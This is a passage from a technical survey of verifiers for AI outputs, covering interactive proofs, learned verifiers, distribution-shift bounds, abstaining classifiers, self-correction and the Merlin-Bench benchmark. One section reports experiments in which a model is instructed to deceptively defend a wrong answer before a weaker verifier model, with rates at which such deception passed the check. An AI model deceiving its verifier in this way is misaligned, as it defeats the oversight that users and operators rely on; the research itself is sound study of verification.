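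$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[\text{wrong solution}]\le\epsilon_s,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}[\text{“I don't know”}]\le(1-\gamma)+\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s+\delta.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of problems on which the model always has some minimum chance of finding a correct next step, and $\delta$ is a small failure probability. The errors $\epsilon_s$ and $\epsilon_c$ depend on how many wrong steps the verifier can accept and how many right ones it can reject while it learns. Unless the learner is perfectly sound, the limit on wrong solutions is an average over the distribution $\mu$, so soundness is an average-case guarantee too.

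The verifier's verdicts also change what it has to check next, because the model writes a new step after each rejection. *Verify to Amplify* constructs a model that, after the rejection of a correct step, often proposes one wrong step that it otherwise almost never writes. The expert never rejects a correct step, so a verifier trained on the expert's sessions won't have learned to reject that wrong one. Its first false rejection can then lead it to accept a wrong answer. For a verifier class of VC dimension $d$ and $m$ training sessions, a learner that copies the expert must either reject a constant share of right solutions or have a soundness error of at least the order of $d/m$. If the expert instead labels solutions produced under the learner's own verdicts, the soundness error falls to roughly $1/m$. A verifier with a soundness proof doesn't have this problem.

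### Deliberation between two models

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) used existing models as the prover and verifier, without training them. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim, usually for up to 12 turns. An answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changed it.

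They used two sets of expert-level questions, GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (513 questions from many fields). The figures below come from their May 2026 paper and from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which they published in September.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Accepted | Right among accepted | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 93.5% | 51.1% |
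| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

For the first pair, the May paper gives different figures. The verifier accepted answers to 77% of questions, and 84.2% of those answers were right. When it had to issue a challenge before accepting, it accepted answers to 65% of questions, and 89.9% were right. A simpler method, which sampled Sonnet eight times and kept only the questions on which all eight answers agreed, was more accurate than either, with 91.5% right on 72% of questions, though it took more calls to the model. The verifier and the sampling method miss different errors, and answers that both approved were right 96.3% of the time.

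On GPQA, acceptance was a good sign that an answer was right, but rejection was weak evidence of a mistake. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 83 of the 153 right answers that its prover first gave. About 78 of the 86 answers that Flash-Lite did not accept were right. When GPT-5.5-pro, a stronger verifier, replaced Flash-Lite and the prover could retry up to six times, accuracy stayed at 97.3% among accepted answers but fell to 80% among the rest.

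On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones. The gap in accuracy between accepted and other answers may be due to chance, so it is safest to treat Haiku's verdict as uninformative. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. The stronger pair kept a gap of 28 percentage points, yet 41% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Calculating the gap requires knowing which answers were correct, as the September paper points out, so the May paper is wrong to describe the gap's collapse as a warning that needs no known answers. An operator without an answer key would see only that the verifier was still accepting some answers and rejecting others.

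The September paper also tested deliberate deception, by giving Sonnet the right answer and telling it to defend a wrong one. Together, the experiments give four error rates for the same verifier:

| Wrong answers that Sonnet defended before Haiku | Accepted |
|---|---|
| GPQA, told to defend a wrong answer | 6.1% |
| GPQA, also told that the verifier was a smaller model | 9.1% |
| GPQA, Sonnet's own mistakes | 14.9% |
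| Last Exam, Sonnet's own mistakes | 32.1% |

Sonnet's honest mistakes passed the verifier more often than its deliberate ones. The comparison is rough because there were only 47 honest mistakes on GPQA, but a plausible explanation is that a model's own mistakes fall on hard questions, where a weaker verifier is also likely to misjudge the answer. A test that uses deliberate mistakes can therefore make a verifier look safer than it is.

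### What a human verifier would need

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when a person's checks do give a guarantee against every prover. It needs three numbers for each round $i$. A false claim passes a correctly executed check with probability at most $q_i$. The person executes the check correctly with probability at least $c_i$. An honest model gives an adequate reply with probability at least $a_i$. If the person accepts a claim only after it passes all $n$ checks, then

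$$\Pr[\text{false claim accepted}]\le\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-c_i(1-q_i)\bigr),\qquad \Pr[\text{true claim accepted}]\ge\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_ic_i.$$

Both products shrink as $n$ grows, so each extra check protects against false claims and gives a true one another chance to fail.

Suppose an organizer wants to check a model's answer that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists 100 requirements, draws one at random each round and compares the schedule with the records. A schedule that violates one requirement passes a correctly executed check with probability 0.99. If the organizer executes 90% of checks correctly, the schedule must pass 332 checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad one below 5%. The guaranteed minimum chance that a good schedule passes all 332 is practically zero.

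Checks that catch more errors work much better. To check a claimed product of two matrices, a person can multiply both sides by a random vector, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In the paper's example, five such checks limit false acceptance to 3.3% and guarantee that a true claim passes at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort gives 6.2% and 94%, so it misses a 5% target for false acceptance. These figures assume rates of human error, since no people took part in the study.

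The number $c_i$ is the hardest to justify. It must hold after every possible conversation, even when the prover presents accurate replies in a way that makes the reader more likely to err, so an average success rate across reviewers or tasks is not enough. The deliberation experiments met none of these conditions, because their verifier model followed no prescribed checks, and *Trust but Verify* assumes that the prover honestly defends its best answer.

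### Which parts of the guarantee survive

Two of these results preserve worst-case soundness, which is the best argument that it can survive. The learner that requires unanimity never accepts a wrong step from any source. The organizer's random checks limit false acceptance against every prover, because the model can't influence which requirement is checked. Neither result requires people to understand the prover or to write down a complete rule for recognizing right answers.

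The best objection is that both results depend on assumptions that experiments can refute but not confirm. One assumes that the candidates include a perfect verifier, and the other assumes that human reliability stays above some minimum under any presentation an adversary might choose. The objection is decisive for the neural verifiers built so far, because researchers have measured their error rates but do not know their soundness error $s$.

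The weaker guarantee carries over more easily, since an operator can still measure verifiability by counting acceptances. But without a valid $s$, that count no longer implies a minimum accuracy. Haiku accepted 158 of Sonnet's 513 first answers on Humanity's Last Exam. An operator who used the 9.1% from the deception test as the soundness error would calculate that at least 24% of the 513 were right, but only 19% were.

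## What happens on unfamiliar inputs

An operator measures a model's verifiability on inputs from one distribution, $\mu$, but users may later send off-distribution inputs, which come from another. Soundness still holds on these because its definition covers every input. An honest prover could also still prove every right answer. But the trained model may succeed less often, because verifiability is only an average over $\mu$.

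### How far verifiability can fall

Let $\mu$ be the old distribution, $\nu$ the new one, and $r(x)$ the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer to input $x$. Verifiability is the average of $r(x)$, written $\beta_\mu$ for old inputs and $\beta_\nu$ for new ones. The model stays the same, so only the weights in this average change.

One measure of the change is the total variation distance $\Delta$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give a short argument about classifiers that may abstain, which applies equally to rejections. To draw an input from $\nu$, one can draw an input from $\mu$ and then replace it with probability $\Delta$. Only a replacement can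 turn an acceptance into a rejection, so

$$\beta_\nu\ \ge\ \beta_\mu-\Delta.$$

They also prove a bound for the case where no input becomes more than $B$ times likelier. The failure rate then grows at most $B$-fold:

$$1-\beta_\nu=\sum_x \nu(x)\,(1-r(x))\ \le\ B\sum_x \mu(x)\,(1-r(x))=B\,(1-\beta_\mu).$$

If a model has a verifiability of 0.96 on the old inputs, a distance of 0.3 between the old and new inputs guarantees a verifiability of at least 0.66 on the new ones. If inputs can become at most 10 times likelier ($B=10$), up to 40% of attempts may fail, and with $B=25$ all of them may fail. These limits can be reached. For example, if the model always fails on 4% of the old inputs, a user who sends only those inputs makes each of them 25 times likelier, and the verifier rejects every attempt.

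A mixture of the two bounds can be much better than either. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, measure how far $\nu(x)$ exceeds $k\cdot\mu(x)$, added up over all inputs. If this excess is $D_k$, then

$$1-\beta_\nu\ \le\ k\,(1-\beta_\mu)+D_k\qquad\text{for every }k\ge1.$$

Suppose 95% of the new inputs come from one third of the old distribution, in their old proportions, and 5% are of a kind absent from training. The total variation distance is about 0.67, so the bound based on it guarantees a verifiability of only 29%. The second bound guarantees nothing, because the new kind of input previously had probability zero. But the familiar inputs are only 2.85 times as likely as before, so the mixed bound limits failures to 2.85 × 4% + 5%, or 16.4%.

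A seemingly harmless change can produce a large distance. The divisor network proved 96% of its answers on pairs sampled like its training pairs, in which about half the numbers were below 100. If the two numbers in a pair are independent, both are 100 or above in a quarter of such pairs, compared with 98% of pairs drawn uniformly from 1 to 10,000. The distance is therefore at least 0.73, so the first bound can guarantee a success rate of at most 23% on uniform pairs. The network may do far better than that, but the 96% is not evidence that it does.

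A single fixed input has no guarantee. Someone who wants the greatest common divisor of 6,765 and 4,181, which takes 18 rounds of Euclid's method, is in effect using a distribution that gives this pair a probability of 1. The network could fail on this pair every time and still have a verifiability of 96%.

These bounds are most useful before the new inputs arrive. Afterwards, an operator can count how many of a sample are accepted, although an attacker can change the inputs again after the count. Measuring the total variation distance is much harder. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, recall that testing whether $n$ yes-or-no features are uniformly random takes on the order of $2^{n/2}$ samples, or about a quadrillion for 100 features. Testing only for differences that some limited class of yes-or-no rules could detect takes far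 fewer samples, at most on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference that matters and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Counting acceptances needs few samples because it uses only one rule.

Gozon and Tian list a related open problem. The questions and replies in the proof may be unnatural even when the inputs are natural. Measured verifiability already includes the failures this causes, but those failures can make it low even on natural inputs.

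### Why accepted answers can become less reliable

A shift can also make accepted answers less trustworthy, even though the soundness error $s$ is fixed. Let $w$ be the share of inputs that the model answers wrongly, and $c$ the share that it answers correctly with a proof that the verifier accepts. Then

$$\text{share of accepted answers that are wrong}\ \le\ \frac{s\,w}{s\,w+c}.$$

If $s=0.01$ and the model gives wrong answers to 1% of familiar inputs and proves right answers to 96%, at most about one accepted answer in 10,000 is wrong. If it gives wrong answers to 90% of unfamiliar inputs and proves right answers to only 2%, then with the same $s$, up to 31% of accepted answers are wrong. The verifier still stops 99% of wrong answers, but the model gives far more of them and proves far fewer right answers.

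A much smaller soundness error repairs this:

| Soundness error | Wrong among accepted, familiar inputs | Wrong among accepted, unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 9,600 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 960,000 | 1 in 220 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 96 million | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0 | none | none |

A verifier that asks random questions can get from the first row to the third by repeating its check three times with fresh random choices and requiring a pass each time. This rejects no additional right answers if the model passes every run on inputs where it can prove its answer.

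An operator without an answer key doesn't know $w$ or $c$, but can measure $A$, the share of inputs whose answers the verifier accepts. Accepted wrong answers make up at most a share $s$ of all inputs, so at most $s/A$ of accepted answers are wrong. If the operator expects $A$ to be at least 2% and wants no more than one in 10,000 accepted answers to be wrong, they need a soundness error $s$ of at most two in a million. The graph protocol reaches that in 19 rounds. If $A$ falls to $s$ or below, every accepted answer could be wrong.

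A learned verifier has no fixed $s$, so a shift can affect both the verifier and the model it checks. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. If the model is right on 70% of familiar questions, about 93% of the accepted answers are right. If it is right on only 14% of unfamiliar questions, about half of the accepted answers are wrong, even if the verifier's acceptance rates stay the same. If the verifier instead accepts right and wrong answers equally often, 86% of the accepted answers are wrong.

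### Classifiers that abstain on unfamiliar inputs

Learning theorists have found a similar asymmetry for tasks that have no verifier. In PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced, a learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution $\mu$ and unlabelled inputs from a test distribution $\nu$. An unknown yes-or-no function $f$ from a known class determines all the right labels. The learner outputs a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which it will answer, and abstains on the rest. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result must satisfy

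$$\Pr_{x\sim\nu}[x\in S\ \text{and}\ h(x)\neq f(x)]+\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[x\notin S]\ \le\ \epsilon.$$

This limits errors on any test distribution, but limits abstentions only on the training distribution. No useful limit on test abstentions holds in general, because the training examples may contain no information about the new inputs. By the same argument as for verifiability, the learner abstains on at most a share $\epsilon+\Delta$ of test inputs.

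Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows when $f$ fits the training data exactly:

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If there is a rival, reject every input on which the two disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

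Suppose a machine is safe to run within one unknown range of temperatures. In the training data, it was safe from 20 to 60 degrees and unsafe at 10 and below and at 75 and above. Every range that starts between 10 and 20 and ends between 60 and 75 fits these examples. If many test inputs lie between 60 and 75 degrees, Rejectron finds another of these ranges that disagrees with $h$ there, and rejects the temperatures where the two differ. If only a few do, it accepts them, since they can't cause many errors.

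The true function $f$ also agrees with all the training examples. If $h$ still gave wrong answers on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, $f$ would be a rival and the search would continue. Each round removes more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds. Rejectron never rejects a training example, so with enough examples it rarely rejects a new input from the same distribution.

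Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with $n$ examples of each kind and a class of VC dimension $d$, the error rate is at most $2\epsilon^*$ and the abstention rate at most $\epsilon^*$, where

$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

A class of ranges has $d=2$. With a million examples of each kind and 99% confidence, $\epsilon^*$ is about 1.5%. Halving it takes roughly four times as much data, whereas the error of ordinary learning without a shift is proportional to $d/n$. They also prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs.

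Kalai and Kanade avoid the slower rate by setting a price for abstaining. Each error costs 1 and each abstention costs $\alpha$. Their algorithm chooses abstentions that minimize the worst possible cost over all functions that fit the training data. The expected cost is at most

$$\alpha\,\Delta+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}.$$

For the temperature range with 10,000 examples of each kind, an abstention cost of 0.1 and a distance of 0.3, that is about 0.036. Nearly all of it comes from abstaining on inputs that training didn't cover.

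These learners give a weaker guarantee than a sound verifier, which can check one answer at a time. They need a batch of test inputs and limit only the share of errors, so a particular wrong answer may still get through. The batch does help against an attacker who finds one mistake and repeats it. Goldwasser and colleagues simulated such an attack on a classifier of handwritten lower-case letters, and in a separate test they mixed in capital letters. A version of their algorithm that ignores the labels was highly accurate on the letters it kept, and most of those it rejected were the attacker's images or capitals.

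The guarantee also depends on one function in the class giving the right labels in both training and use. If even the best function is wrong on 1% of inputs from each distribution, every learner will in some cases have errors and abstentions on the order of 10% (the square root of 1%) or more.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to sequences of actions. The learner sees an expert's actions in one environment, but only the situations the expert encountered in another. It compares its policy with a few others that also match all the expert's recorded actions, and stops as soon as one of them would act differently. For example, a car trained on dry, sunny roads pulls over in a blizzard. For policies that make no random choices, the chance of stopping in the training environment and the extra loss before stopping in the new one both fall roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$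 with $n$ recordings from each environment. Neither depends directly on the number of steps in a run.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the best-fitting function in a class, which is NP-hard even for some simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the task easier by letting the learner reject the whole test set. It either accepts and outputs a classifier or rejects, and it must meet two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

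- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier is wrong on at most a share $\epsilon$ of the test distribution.
- Completeness: if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

The basic algorithm compares the moments of the training and test inputs, which are averages of products of input features. If any moment up to degree $k$ differs noticeably, it rejects the test inputs. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training labels and classifies inputs by the polynomial's sign. With 100 features and $k=3$, it compares about 177,000 averages.

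The method works for functions that lie between an upper and a lower polynomial whose average squared gap on the training inputs is small. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average is nearly the same on the training and test inputs if enough of their moments match. A polynomial that did well in training then also does well on the test inputs, and the learner needs no test labels.

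Such a certificate can require a lot of computation. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan consider functions that give a yes-or-no answer based on $D$ yes-or-no features, where switching a feature on never changes the answer from yes to no. For a fixed error rate, known algorithms learn these functions in roughly $2^{\sqrt D}$ time, but any learner that meets the two conditions needs time exponential in $D$.

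The completeness condition is also weak, because it lets the learner reject everything after a tiny shift. The moment test can reject everything even when the total variation distance is far smaller than the permitted error. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gives learners that must accept if the distance is at most a constant multiple of $\epsilon$. These learners first remove regions that consist almost entirely of outliers. They then check only that no squared polynomial has a much larger average than it had in training, so the moments no longer have to match.

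Some large shifts are harmless too. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) describes learners that must accept a wide range of test distributions, including some far from the training distribution. For one kind of classifier, the learner checks whether too many test inputs lie close to the boundary between yes and no, where small errors in the learned boundary can change the answer. This check is fast and separate from training, so a user with little computing power could run it on someone else's model.

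In 2026, Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that rejecting whole test sets is no easier than PQ learning if nothing is known about the training distribution. Rejecting a test set shows that the learner can tell test inputs from training inputs at least slightly better than chance. The researchers combine many of these weak tests to divide the inputs into regions, and use them to build a PQ learner. In regions the original learner accepts, the PQ learner uses the original learner's classifier. It abstains where nearly all inputs come from the test distribution, and may answer anything where nearly all come from the training distribution, since few test inputs fall there.

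Without assumptions about the training inputs, even classifiers that compare a weighted sum with a threshold are therefore hard to learn with such a certificate. An efficient method would also solve the long-standing problem of efficiently learning formulas that join groups of "and" conditions with "or". The difficulty disappears if the learner can choose inputs and get their labels before it sees the test set.

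Assumptions about the training inputs also help. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a PQ learner for those same formulas when the training inputs are uniformly random. For a formula of size $m$, this learner reduces the running time from about $D^{\sqrt m}$ to about $D^{\log^2 m}$, ignoring constants in the exponents.

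If no function in the class fits all the data, the guarantees include $\lambda$, the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single function achieves. The standard guarantee allowed an error of $\lambda$ plus the best possible training error. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removed the second term. If training and test data have the same distribution and the best function is wrong on 5% of them, the limit on error falls from about 15% to about 10%.

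Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ without test labels. If a law changes after training, for example, the right labels may change while the inputs look the same, and the learner may accept a classifier that is now often wrong. A sound verifier checks each answer against a definition of a right answer, so it avoids this weakness as long as someone updates that definition.

### Correcting a model on every input

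For some functions, an operator can turn success on most inputs into success on every input. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld introduced this method, called self-correction, in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (1993). Suppose a model $M$ computes a linear function $f$ correctly on all but a share $\delta$ of inputs. Linear means that $f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)$, in arithmetic that wraps around at some fixed number. To find $f(x)$, the operator draws a uniformly random $r$ and calculates $M(x+r)-M(r)$.

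Whatever $x$ is, $x+r$ is equally likely to be any input, and so is $r$. Each of the two calls is therefore wrong with probability at most $\delta$, and

$$\Pr_r[M(x+r)-M(r)\neq f(x)]\ \le\ 2\delta\qquad\text{for every }x.$$

Suppose $f(x)$ is the remainder when $7x$ is divided by 101, and a model is wrong on the ten inputs from 40 to 49. Asked directly for $f(45)$, it always fails. The operator can instead pick a random number, such as 73, and ask for $f(118)$, which equals $f(17)$, and $f(73)$. The model correctly answers 18 and 6, and the difference is 12, the correct value of $f(45)$. Of the 101 random numbers, 20 cause an error, so the failure rate falls from 100% to about 20%. Repeating the calculation with 15 random numbers and taking the most common result reduces it to less than 0.5%. In Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003), the same procedure corrects a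 program that is wrong on a fifth of its inputs.

With a sound verifier, the operator can retry instead of taking a majority vote. The model proves its answers for $x+r$ and $r$, and if the verifier rejects either of them, the operator draws a new $r$. With a verifiability of 96% on uniformly random inputs, each attempt succeeds with probability at least 92% on every $x$, and three attempts all fail at most about once in 2,000 cases. Even with a verifiability of 60%, each attempt succeeds at least 20% of the time, and 20 attempts raise the chance of success to nearly 99%. Each attempt produces a wrong result with probability at most $2s$. Retrying therefore gives the trained model completeness on every input, even if the input distribution shifts.

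Self-correction requires $f$ to be random self-reducible, meaning that its value at any input can be computed easily from its values at random inputs. Warmbrand lists integer multiplication, modular exponentiation and matrix multiplication over a finite field among the functions with this property. To multiply $x$ by $y$, one splits each into two random parts, uses the program to compute the four products of those parts, and adds the results, correcting for wraparound. If the program is wrong on at most 1/16 of products, each attempt is wrong at most a quarter of the time.

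Experts used to derive these identities by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes Bitween, a system that searches for them by running a program on random values and then formally verifies what it finds. In one version, a language model suggests which related inputs to try.

Most tasks have no such identity. A lawyer's opinion of a contract can't be calculated from opinions of random strings of text, and those strings would be far less familiar to a model than the contract. Greatest common divisors don't have the right structure either. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, but adding 1 to the first number changes it to 3, and adding 1 to the second number instead changes it to 4.

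When a network fails on a greatest common divisor problem, an operator can sometimes get the answer by adding one number to the other, which leaves the divisor unchanged. If the network fails on 212 and 159, the operator can try 371 and 159. The coefficients 1 and −2 prove the answer 53 for that pair, and since 371 is 212 + 159, they convert to 1 and −1 for the original pair. The verifier checks the converted proof, so soundness is unaffected. But every pair the operator can reach this way consists of two multiples of 53, and only about one in 2,809 uniformly random pairs does. A network could fail on all such pairs and still prove 96% of its answers.

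## Why right answers are rejected, and how often

No verifier of computer programs can be sound, always finish, and accept every correct program. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial property of behaviour. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Giving the right answer on every input is such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, which is easy to count.

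### The limit for programs

No algorithm can accept every correct program for computing greatest common divisors and reject every faulty one. For any program $Q$ that needs no input, we can build a program $P$ that works as follows. Given two numbers $a$ and $b$, $P$ first runs $Q$ for $a+b$ steps. If $Q$ has stopped by then, $P$ outputs the greatest common divisor plus 1. Otherwise it outputs the greatest common divisor. So $P$ is right on every input exactly when $Q$ runs forever. A verifier that judged every such $P$ correctly could be used to determine which programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

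Certificates do not remove the limit. If every correct $P$ had a certificate that a sound verifier accepts, one could run $Q$ and, in parallel, try every possible certificate in turn. Eventually either $Q$ would stop or a certificate would pass, which would again settle whether $Q$ runs forever. So for any such verifier, some correct programs have no certificate that it accepts.

Rice's theorem doesn't predict how often this happens. A model that writes its own program can also avoid the theorem's limit, because it needs only one program that it can prove correct. To compute greatest common divisors, it can use Euclid's method instead of a program like $P$. The limit matters more when someone asks for a proof about existing code. It doesn't affect the divisor verifier, whose false rejections all occur because the model failed to find a valid proof that exists.

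### Two ways to count

Let $a$ be the share of inputs that a model answers correctly, $c$ the share that it answers correctly with a proof the verifier accepts, and $A$ the share on which the verifier accepts, rightly or wrongly. The false-rejection rate is the share of right answers that the verifier rejects:

$$f=\frac{a-c}{a}.$$

Someone who sees a rejection needs a different number, the share of rejections that are false:

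$$\frac{a-c}{1-A}.$$

The divisor verifier makes no soundness error, so $c$ and $A$ both equal the model's verifiability. The accuracy and verifiability that Amit and colleagues measured then give both numbers:

| Training | Right but rejected | All rejected | False-rejection rate | Share of rejections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Transcripts | 38.5% | 39.7% | 39% | 97% |
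| Transcripts, then reinforcement learning | 20.6% | 21.7% | 21% | 95% |
| Annotated transcripts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 3% | 65% |

The three models that learned to write proofs answer between 1.1% and 1.4% of inputs wrongly, and the verifier rejects all of those answers. The models differ in how many of their right answers it also rejects. After training on plain transcripts, the model has its answers rejected on 39.7% of inputs, including 38.5% where the answer is right, so a rejected answer is 97% likely to be right. With annotation, the verifier rejects answers on 4.0% of inputs, including 2.6% where the answer is right, so a rejected answer is about 65% likely to be right.

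A better prover can therefore make a rejection more informative, even though nobody has changed the verifier. When the soundness error is zero,

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{wrong}\mid\text{rejected}]}{\Pr[\text{right}\mid\text{rejected}]}=\frac{1-a}{a}\cdot\frac{1}{f}.$$

A rejection multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by $1/f$, where $f$ is the share of right answers that are rejected. That factor is about 38 for the annotated model, 4.8 after reinforcement learning and 2.6 after plain transcripts. For the model that never learned to write proofs it is 1, so a rejection gives no information about whether the answer is right.

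Higher accuracy has the opposite effect. If a model were right on 99.9% of inputs and proved its answers on 99%, its false-rejection rate would be below 1%, but 90% of its rejections would be false because the model would make few mistakes for the verifier to catch. The 65% for the annotated model is also uncertain. Among 1,000 test pairs, 4% is only 40 rejections, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 50% to 80%.

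### Merlin-Bench

In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models on subjects where proofs are harder than they are for greatest common divisors. Their benchmark, Merlin-Bench, has 100 cases from 15 families of problems. In each case, an AI agent has ten minutes and one attempt to convince a verifier, and it may write and run its own code.

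In 36 cases the agent sends one certificate. In one such task, the agent must find the largest amount that can flow through a network of pipes from a source to a drain. It submits a flow and a cut, which is a set of pipes whose removal would separate the source from the drain. If the flow carries 200 units and the pipes in the cut can carry exactly 200, no flow can be larger. The verifier only has to add up numbers to check this.

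Another 40 cases use several rounds of questions, as in the graph and sum-check protocols. Shu and colleagues prove that every family in this tier has a soundness error below $2^{-23}$, about one in eight million. In five of the six families, an honest prover that follows the protocol always passes. In the sixth, the verifier's random choices make such a prover fail less than once in ten billion attempts, so chance explains practically none of the failures.

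The last 24 cases use existing proof checkers: Lean, Dafny, and a checker for DRAT, a format for proofs that no setting of a formula's variables makes it true. Shu and colleagues tested ten models, five of which appear here with the number of cases each passed in one run:

| Model | Certificates (36) | Several rounds (40) | Lean, Dafny, DRAT (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
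| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

Over three runs, Sol averaged 62.0 and Terra 41.3. These scores measure how often an agent completes a proof within the rules. Not all failures are false rejections, because some agents ran out of time before they had a proof to submit and others never found the answer. The benchmark contains only claims that have a valid proof, so it can't show how much a failure should lower confidence in a claim.

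The scores are also not typical of ordinary use, because Shu and colleagues chose difficult cases. An AI agent built each case around a hidden structure that makes the problem manageable. The researchers kept a case only if Sol could finish it when given the structure and a reference solution, and at least one weaker model failed without that help.

#### The right method and still no proof

Shu and colleagues looked at how Sol and Terra failed in the 40 cases with several rounds. Sol failed 16 and Terra failed 31. Sol had chosen an adequate method in eight of its failures, and Terra in seven, but the agent then made a mistake in the calculation or the code, lost track of the conversation, or did not finish.

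They also counted protocol errors, such as a badly formatted message or a repeated step, and found them in 7 of Sol's 16 failed runs and 18 of Terra's 31. Sol's failed runs took 532 seconds on average, close to the 600-second limit, while its successful runs took 269 seconds. Terra's failed runs averaged 436 seconds, partly because a protocol error can end a run early.

When Shu and colleagues removed every tool except the connection to the verifier on 18 of the certificate cases, Sol's passes fell from 12 to 2 and Terra's from 10 to 2. With tools, Sol passed all 18 of the easier cases, for which textbooks give fast algorithms, and Terra passed 17.

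They then gave Terra different kinds of advice on the 40 cases with several rounds:

| Advice | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Practical tips, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time to submit | 14 |
| A general approach to this type of problem | 9 |
| How the instance is constructed, with a strategy for it | 22 |

The general approach helped Terra find a method, and cases in which it lacked an adequate one fell from 24 to 18. But cases in which it had the right method and still failed rose from seven to 13, so total failures stayed at 31. Practical tips that contained no mathematics added five passes.

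Agents also did better with written notes on earlier attempts. On an enlarged set of 48 cases in Lean, Dafny and DRAT, Terra passed 36% with notes that drew on no earlier attempts, 43% with notes from its own attempts at the other tiers, and 51% with notes from Sol's. The verifiers were the same throughout. Verifiability therefore depends on the model, its tools and its instructions, and an operator who changes any of these has to measure it again.

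### Checkers that compare answers with a key

The programs that compare a model's answers with stored solutions during reinforcement learning often reject right answers because of how the model wrote them. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on a DeepSeek model's answers to questions from four datasets. They used GPT-4o's judgments as the reference after finding that 1,000 of them agreed closely with human judgments.

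More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were right. But the checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average, 22% on the hardest dataset, and more than 40% on general science questions. A rule-based checker may not treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as the same answer. Right answers from stronger models were rejected more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the complex questions that only those models can solve.

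*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often rejected answers were right. Xu and colleagues collected 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had rejected and asked two language models to judge them again. Both models judged 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, to be right. Xu and colleagues read 200 of these and found one that was wrong. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all answers.

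The 38.5% and the 14% are compatible because the first is a share of all rejections and the second is a share of all right answers. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions, and the checker rejects 14% of its right answers and all its wrong ones. The checker then rejects 31.2% of all answers, made up of the 20% that are wrong and 11.2% that are right, so about 36% of its rejections are false.

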